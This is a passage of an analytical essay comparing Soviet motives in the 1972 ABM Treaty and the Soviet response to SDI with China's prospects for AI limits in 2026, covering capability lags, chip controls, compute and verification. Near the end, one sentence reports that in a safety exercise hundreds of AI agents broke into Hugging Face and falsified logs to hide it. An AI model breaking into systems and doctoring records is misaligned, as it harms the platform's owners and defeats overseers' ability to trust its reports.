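If this account is right, at least some people in Moscow thought the Soviet Union might lead in one kind of missile defense, or wanted to protect a well-connected colleague's project. Neither motive fits well with a government that expected the United States to win any defensive race, though such a government could have expected to lose with radars and interceptors and still hoped to do better with lasers. The treaty's terms suited that hope, because Soviet scientists could keep testing their laser on land at an approved test range, while Article V kept American lasers out of space.

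American negotiators remembered the discussions differently. They said the United States proposed that the treaty cover every kind of ABM technology, and the Soviet delegation eventually accepted this. In March 1987 Smith, Garthoff and six other American negotiators wrote that they were convinced the Soviet negotiators had also understood the treaty to ban all space-based defenses, whatever technology they used.

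The accounts may describe two parts of the same bargain, in which Soviet diplomats accepted broad coverage but wanted to postpone limits on a system like their own laser. The American version is also a problem for the fear explanation, because in it the country with the better technology asked for a ban on future weapons. We would expect the country that feared those weapons to have asked for the ban.

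Podvig reports that in 1978 the Soviet Union ended Terra-3, a large program to develop high-power lasers for missile defense, because the lasers had not achieved the performance needed to destroy a warhead. Statement D remained, and in 1985 the Reagan administration used it to support a "broad" interpretation of the treaty. The administration argued that the United States could develop and test the new kinds of system in space, and that the two countries had to agree on limits only before deploying them.

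*ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) sets out a textual argument for this, which is that Statement D would be superfluous if the treaty's definition of an ABM system already covered future weapons. It adds that the ban on rapid reloading does not address lasers, which can fire continuously. Defenders of the older, "narrow" interpretation replied that Article II describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, so the list only gave examples of what the treaty covered.

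Even people who agreed on the interpretation had trouble deciding what it prohibited. About fifteen years after the treaty, Paul Nitze and John Rhinelander, who had both worked on the negotiations, discussed which devices counted as components, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Nitze had talked about this with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, and they had listed lasers, particle beams and kinetic energy (destroying a target by collision) as other physical principles. Velikhov's approach was to set numerical thresholds for such devices, much as the negotiators had done for radars in 1972.

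The Soviet Union protested against the broad interpretation but could not stop the Americans from adopting it. Podvig gives most of the credit for defeating it to the US Senate, which objected to a president reinterpreting a treaty without its consent. He thinks Moscow would otherwise have had serious trouble holding the United States to the narrow interpretation. By then, the protection the treaty gave the Soviet Union against American space weapons depended heavily on a dispute between two branches of the American government.

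### The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative

SDI put the Soviet Union in much the same position as the fear explanation describes for 1972. The United States was starting a large program in technologies where it was strong, and according to RIAC it spent $14.7 billion on the program between 1985 and 1989. The evidence on what happened in Moscow is much better than for 1972, because Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee official whom Hines interviewed, kept official documents and his own notes, which Podvig used to reconstruct the Soviet response.

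In March 1983 Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. But Podvig finds that neither the leaders nor the armed forces and defense industry recognized the scale of the American program that year. A commission led by Velikhov then studied laser and particle-beam weapons and concluded that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000.

The defense industry was more enthusiastic, because it saw a chance to get money for its own projects. In July 1985 the government approved two large programs that industry had proposed, D-20 for ground-based missile defenses and SK-1000 for space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. Together they were meant to give the Soviet Union the technology for a multilayered defense by 1995, in case it decided to deploy one. Many of the projects in these programs were older work under new names.

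One of them, Skif, shows how far the effort was from producing a weapon. Designers had been working since 1976 on a spacecraft that would attack satellites with a laser, but had no laser suitable for space. In 1985 the government ordered them to launch a mockup quickly. By early 1987 Soviet leaders were worried that weapon tests in orbit would hurt their position in the arms talks, so officials canceled most of the planned experiments. The spacecraft launched in May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

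Soviet leaders meanwhile turned to cheaper ways of defeating an American defense. Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked the armed forces and industry for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures. Engineers studied missiles whose engines burned out sooner, giving the defense less time to attack them, and missiles that rotated so that a laser would not heat one spot. They also designed a version of a large ICBM with eight separate second stages, so the defense would face eight targets soon after launch.

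Another part of the response, Kontseptsiya-R, consisted mainly of weapons for attacking the defense's satellites. Soviet officials estimated that it would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. Podvig warns that estimates of Soviet military costs are very unreliable, but Kontseptsiya-R would probably still be much cheaper even if these were far off.

Former Soviet officials usually insisted that they had recognized SDI's limits very early, but admitted that it had seriously worried the leadership. Podvig cites the memoir by Marshal Akhromeev and Kornienko on this point. As chief of the General Staff at the time, Akhromeev warned publicly that an American defense would force the Soviet Union to add both missiles and defenses. The documents support the claim that cheap countermeasures were available, although the Politburo approved the main programs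 only in 1987, after four years of concern about SDI.

In an earlier version of the research, Podvig (2013) grants that Soviet behavior in the talks was "not inconsistent" with worry about American technological superiority. At Reykjavik, for example, Moscow offered large cuts in offensive weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan would not limit SDI. But he finds no sign in the documents that the Soviet Union considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI. It was willing to delay reductions until the Americans changed their minds. In his view, Soviet leaders mostly treated SDI as an obstacle to the arms agreements they wanted.

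The documents also cast doubt on whether SDI damaged the Soviet economy. Few of the Soviet projects were new, and most never went beyond paper research, so Podvig thinks they probably caused no measurable strain. Nazarkin believed that Washington wanted to draw Moscow into a ruinous race, and he gives the example of a 1989 American invitation for Soviet experts to visit two laboratories working on SDI. Eight leading scientists went, and he could see their interest in their colleagues' work, but the visit did not change Soviet policy.

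Nazarkin was inferring the American negotiators' motives from what they said to him. They could also have been trying to show that their program was harmless. The RIAC essay accepts that some in Washington hoped to exhaust the Soviet economy, but argues that SDI's supporters in the armed forces and industry seriously expected it to work.

The Soviet response to SDI makes it more believable that an earlier Soviet government feared American missile defense, but it can't show that this fear is why Moscow signed in 1972. Brezhnev, Kosygin, Grechko and Keldysh were all dead when Reagan announced the program. Their successors had MIRVs of their own, faced a plan for weapons in space, and had relied on the treaty for more than ten years. They would have had good reason to defend it even if their predecessors had signed for prestige or to save money.

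The 1980s suggest one motive for signing that had little to do with who was ahead. Podvig finds that Soviet political leaders could not resist their defense industry's demands to match the American program. They wanted to limit SDI partly because limits would take away the industry's best argument. Brezhnev, who hated to refuse anyone, could have found the ABM Treaty useful for the same reason, since it let him turn down expensive new defenses without overruling their designers himself. Kataev's papers are unlikely to settle this, because he began advising the Central Committee's secretary for defense industry in 1974, two years after the treaty.

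## What the case implies for a country behind in AI

China trails the United States in AI, and in 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on the technology's risks. If the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty because it expected to lose a missile-defense race, China might want to limit AI for a similar reason. But the Soviet Union resisted some limits when it was behind, and China could do the same.

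### Why a weaker country might accept or refuse limits

A government that expects to lose an AI race may prefer to stop it, even if it doesn't share its rival's view of the dangers. Some American developers fear that advanced systems will escape human control. A Chinese leader could think this unlikely and still want a treaty to keep the United States from getting further ahead.

A government that expects to catch up will refuse any limit that would keep it in second place. In 1970, when the United States had tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union hadn't, Moscow proposed a MIRV ban that left it free to test them. The record on missile numbers is less clear, because in 1967, when the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles, Kosygin wanted talks to cover offensive weapons.

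The choice depends on how likely the weaker government thinks it is to catch up, and on how bad it would be to fall further behind. Suppose it gives catching up a value of 100, a treaty that freezes the present gap a value of 40, and falling far behind a value of 0. If *p* is its chance of catching up, it should prefer the treaty when

40 > 100*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is below 40 percent. Now suppose that falling far behind would also put the country in danger, so its value is −100. The condition becomes

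40 > 100*p* − 100 × (1 − *p*)

and the government should prefer the treaty whenever *p* is below 70 percent. The values are invented, but they show that a government may want limits even if it thinks it will probably catch up.

The calculation assumes that the rival would sign and that each country could detect cheating. The Soviet case therefore suggests five conditions for a treaty:

1. The weaker country expects the gap to last. Soviet leaders may have expected this in missile defense, though the evidence is thin.
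2. The stronger country's progress threatens its security, as American interceptors threatened Soviet retaliation.
3. It has something to trade. Moscow had its own defenses and a growing missile force.
4. The stronger country also wants limits. The United States proposed them first, and Congress was reluctant to pay for Safeguard.
5. Each country can check that the other is complying. Satellites could see the large radars that a missile defense needed.

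### How far behind China is

China's position looks different depending on whether one compares AI models, the chips that run them or the total computing capacity available to developers.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while developers keep control of closed ones. The comparison is a rough guide to how far China trails the United States, because the leading open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese and the leading closed ones American.

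Comparing individual models suggests a similar lag. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Their margins of error overlap, so the true lag could be shorter or longer.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it reported on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as an American model released almost seven months before it.

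Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate for cyber abilities and an older one for general ability. In the table, the first two cyber estimates are AISI's, and the other figures are Epoch's.

| Date of estimate | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months |
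| July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed, but cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that two American models made in April 2026. British and American government testers later found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

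The real gap may also be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is true of Epoch's index, a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. The post adds that people who run private tests sometimes use outside companies to host Chinese models, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

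China's access to American chips lags by years. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips remained off limits. In November Trump suggested the United States could sell them to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

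Chinese companies could get around these restrictions by using American chips in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tried to prevent this by requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt.

The difference in computing capacity is also large. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, while OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well, 148.2 against 150.0. Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if it were far off, GPT-5 would still have used substantially more computing.

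Chinese developers have therefore stayed close with far fewer resources. They may have found more efficient methods, in which case better chips could put them ahead. They may also have learned from American models. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from models such as Anthropic's Claude, a practice known as distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. A developer that relies on distillation can follow closely but will find it hard to take the lead, because the method requires a better model to learn from.

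### Does China expect the gap to last?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says this complicates any talks on cooperation. If he is right, China is in the position the Soviet Union was in with MIRVs in 1970, and we should expect it to resist a freeze.

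Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has argued almost the reverse. He said during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that the two countries could have useful discussions about AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He told the same interviewer that the American lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails. His argument is very close to the claim that the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty because it feared losing a missile-defense race.

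McGuire and Bessent are both Americans describing what Chinese leaders think. Kissinger did the same with Soviet leaders, and he misjudged how they would respond to a proposal to defend only the capitals. Bessent was also defending a policy of keeping the American lead, which gave him a reason to credit that lead for the talks.

China's actions on chips are better evidence, though they are hard to interpret. *美中將設立AI安全機制 健全發展* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that each approved company could buy up to 75,000 H200 chips but that Beijing had not yet let any do so. A government that expected to remain behind would have good reason to take the chips. Beijing may have held back because it expected Chinese chips to improve and wanted to guarantee them a market. It may also have distrusted American hardware or been bargaining for something better.

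A steady lag could also become more worrying. If AI progress became twice as fast, a country that stayed four months behind would be twice as far behind in what its systems could do. Chinese leaders who expect AI to speed up AI research might therefore want limits even though their companies are keeping pace today.

### Does American progress threaten China?

In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay about the abilities of AI models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In a passage quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he warns that "certain nations and organizations" can now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. He says this poses serious risks to China's critical infrastructure and that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's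 political system.

Semenov's complaint to the Americans about Safeguard was similar, and Chen's essay is reasonable evidence that American progress worries Beijing. But Chen heads a security ministry, which gives him an institutional reason to stress foreign threats. He also describes a different kind of danger from the one the Soviets faced. American interceptors threatened one thing, the Soviet ability to retaliate, and a limit on interceptors removed that threat. Chen is worried about spying, hacking and political influence, which are much harder to prevent with a single limit.

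China might also be able to restrain the United States without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if one country tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They could use cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb data centers. The paper, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compares it to mutual assured destruction.

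*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that countries can deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, much as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate. Anything that protected American data centers from attack would then resemble a missile defense, because it would weaken China's threat. China might want to limit such protection for the same reason Moscow wanted to limit interceptors.

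But sabotage is a less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation, because a government can tell when missiles are falling on its cities but would have to guess when a foreign AI project was about to become dangerous. It could easily act too early or too late. Washington might also doubt that China would risk war by bombing data centers in the United States.

### What China has to trade

China's strongest bargaining tool is its control over its exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which American manufacturers need. This control has little to do with AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments were still working on American concerns about shortages, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Mineral controls and American chip restrictions were the two main disputes when Trump and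 Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (HeadTopics, *Xi Jinping and Donald Trump Meet in Shenzhen to Stabilize Trade Relations*, 2026). The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

China could use its minerals to bargain for better chips. They are less useful for getting limits on American AI, because Washington would have to give up something it considers vital in exchange for something it could eventually buy or mine elsewhere. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted limits on their weapons in exchange for limits on the other's, which made it easier to judge whether the terms were fair.

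The nearest equivalent in AI might be for China to stop its companies from releasing the weights of models with strong hacking abilities. AISI points out that a developer can't recall an open-weight model and that users can remove its safeguards. It sees the current lag in open-weight models as a short period in which defenders can prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking abilities. Washington would probably like to extend that period. This would be a major concession for Beijing, because Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

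The United States has also kept export controls on chips, the subject China cares most about, out of the talks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides did not discuss them when Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in September. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if Washington also restricts China's access to computing. Kosygin raised a similar objection at Glassboro to limiting missile defenses alone.

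### Does the United States want limits?

In 1972 the stronger country also wanted a treaty, but Trump has shown no interest in one on AI. In September he dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The next day he called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Bessent had made a similar point in June, when he described a Chinese lead as the biggest AI risk America faced (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

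Trump was responding partly to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had published an essay calling for a global slowdown, which he wrote would require cooperation with China. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because he thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

The reaction in China was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

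We would expect this reaction from a country that refuses to be kept in second place. But Amodei had combined a slowdown with measures to preserve the American lead, so the reaction doesn't show how China would respond to equal limits. Moscow also rejected unequal numbers of ABM sites, then signed a treaty that allowed the Soviet Union and the United States the same number.

So far, the United States and China have agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They announced both after Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, and Beijing wrote "AI."

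In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems."

Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and always keep the technology under human control. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, although Beijing had threatened countermeasures against the new export rule two days earlier. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness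 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that it was still unclear what the incident channel would cover or how it would work.

Xi's position fits the idea that a weaker country wants limits, but he risked little by taking it because he could expect Trump to refuse anything binding. Xi also asked for coordination, which might mean only sharing information.

None of these agreements restricts what either country may build. They are closer to the emergency hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the ABM Treaty. A government would want a hotline whether it expected to win or lose a race, so we can't infer much from the dialogue about whether China fears losing. McGuire thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September results.

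### Could each country check on the other?

AI has no equivalent of the large radars used in missile defense. Satellites can photograph a large data center, but the picture doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions. A developer can also improve a model by changing its software, without adding any equipment visible from outside.

Limits on AI, like limits on MIRVs, would be harder to verify than limits on missile defenses. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the talks produced no MIRV ban partly because Moscow refused to admit inspectors.

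Chips would be easier to track than software because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A treaty might limit how many chips a country puts in one place. But the United States has needed a new rule to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries, which suggests that counting the chips in China would miss some of its computing capacity.

Even the incident channel requires governments to know what their own companies are doing. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the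 other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

### Other differences from missile defense

An interceptor has no civilian use, so the Soviet Union lost almost nothing outside its arms industry by giving up a nationwide defense. AI, by contrast, is a large and growing business. The research firm SemiAnalysis judges in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue. Chinese models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one of its long cyber tests cost about $85 with a leading American model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

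A country can therefore do quite well in second place. In the calculation above, this raises the value of continuing to race, even for a country that never catches up, and makes a treaty less attractive. The benefits of second place matter less if Chinese leaders think the winner of the race could threaten their security.

AI also spreads much faster than missile-defense technology did. Russia did not put a short-range interceptor comparable to Sprint on alert until 1995, about twenty years after the United States. Chinese AI developers usually match American models within months, and companies in other countries can download the Chinese models. Fast copying gives China less reason to fear an American lead. It also makes a two-country treaty less useful, because developers elsewhere could build on models that are already public.

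Governments also have less control over AI than they had over missile defense. The US Army was the only customer for Safeguard, and Congress could end the program by refusing to fund it. American AI companies raise their own money and sell to the public, so a president who agreed to limits would need a way to enforce them on several rich competitors. Beijing may find this easier, since it kept Chinese companies from buying chips that the United States had approved for export. If so, Chinese leaders could reasonably worry that a treaty would bind their companies more tightly than American ones.
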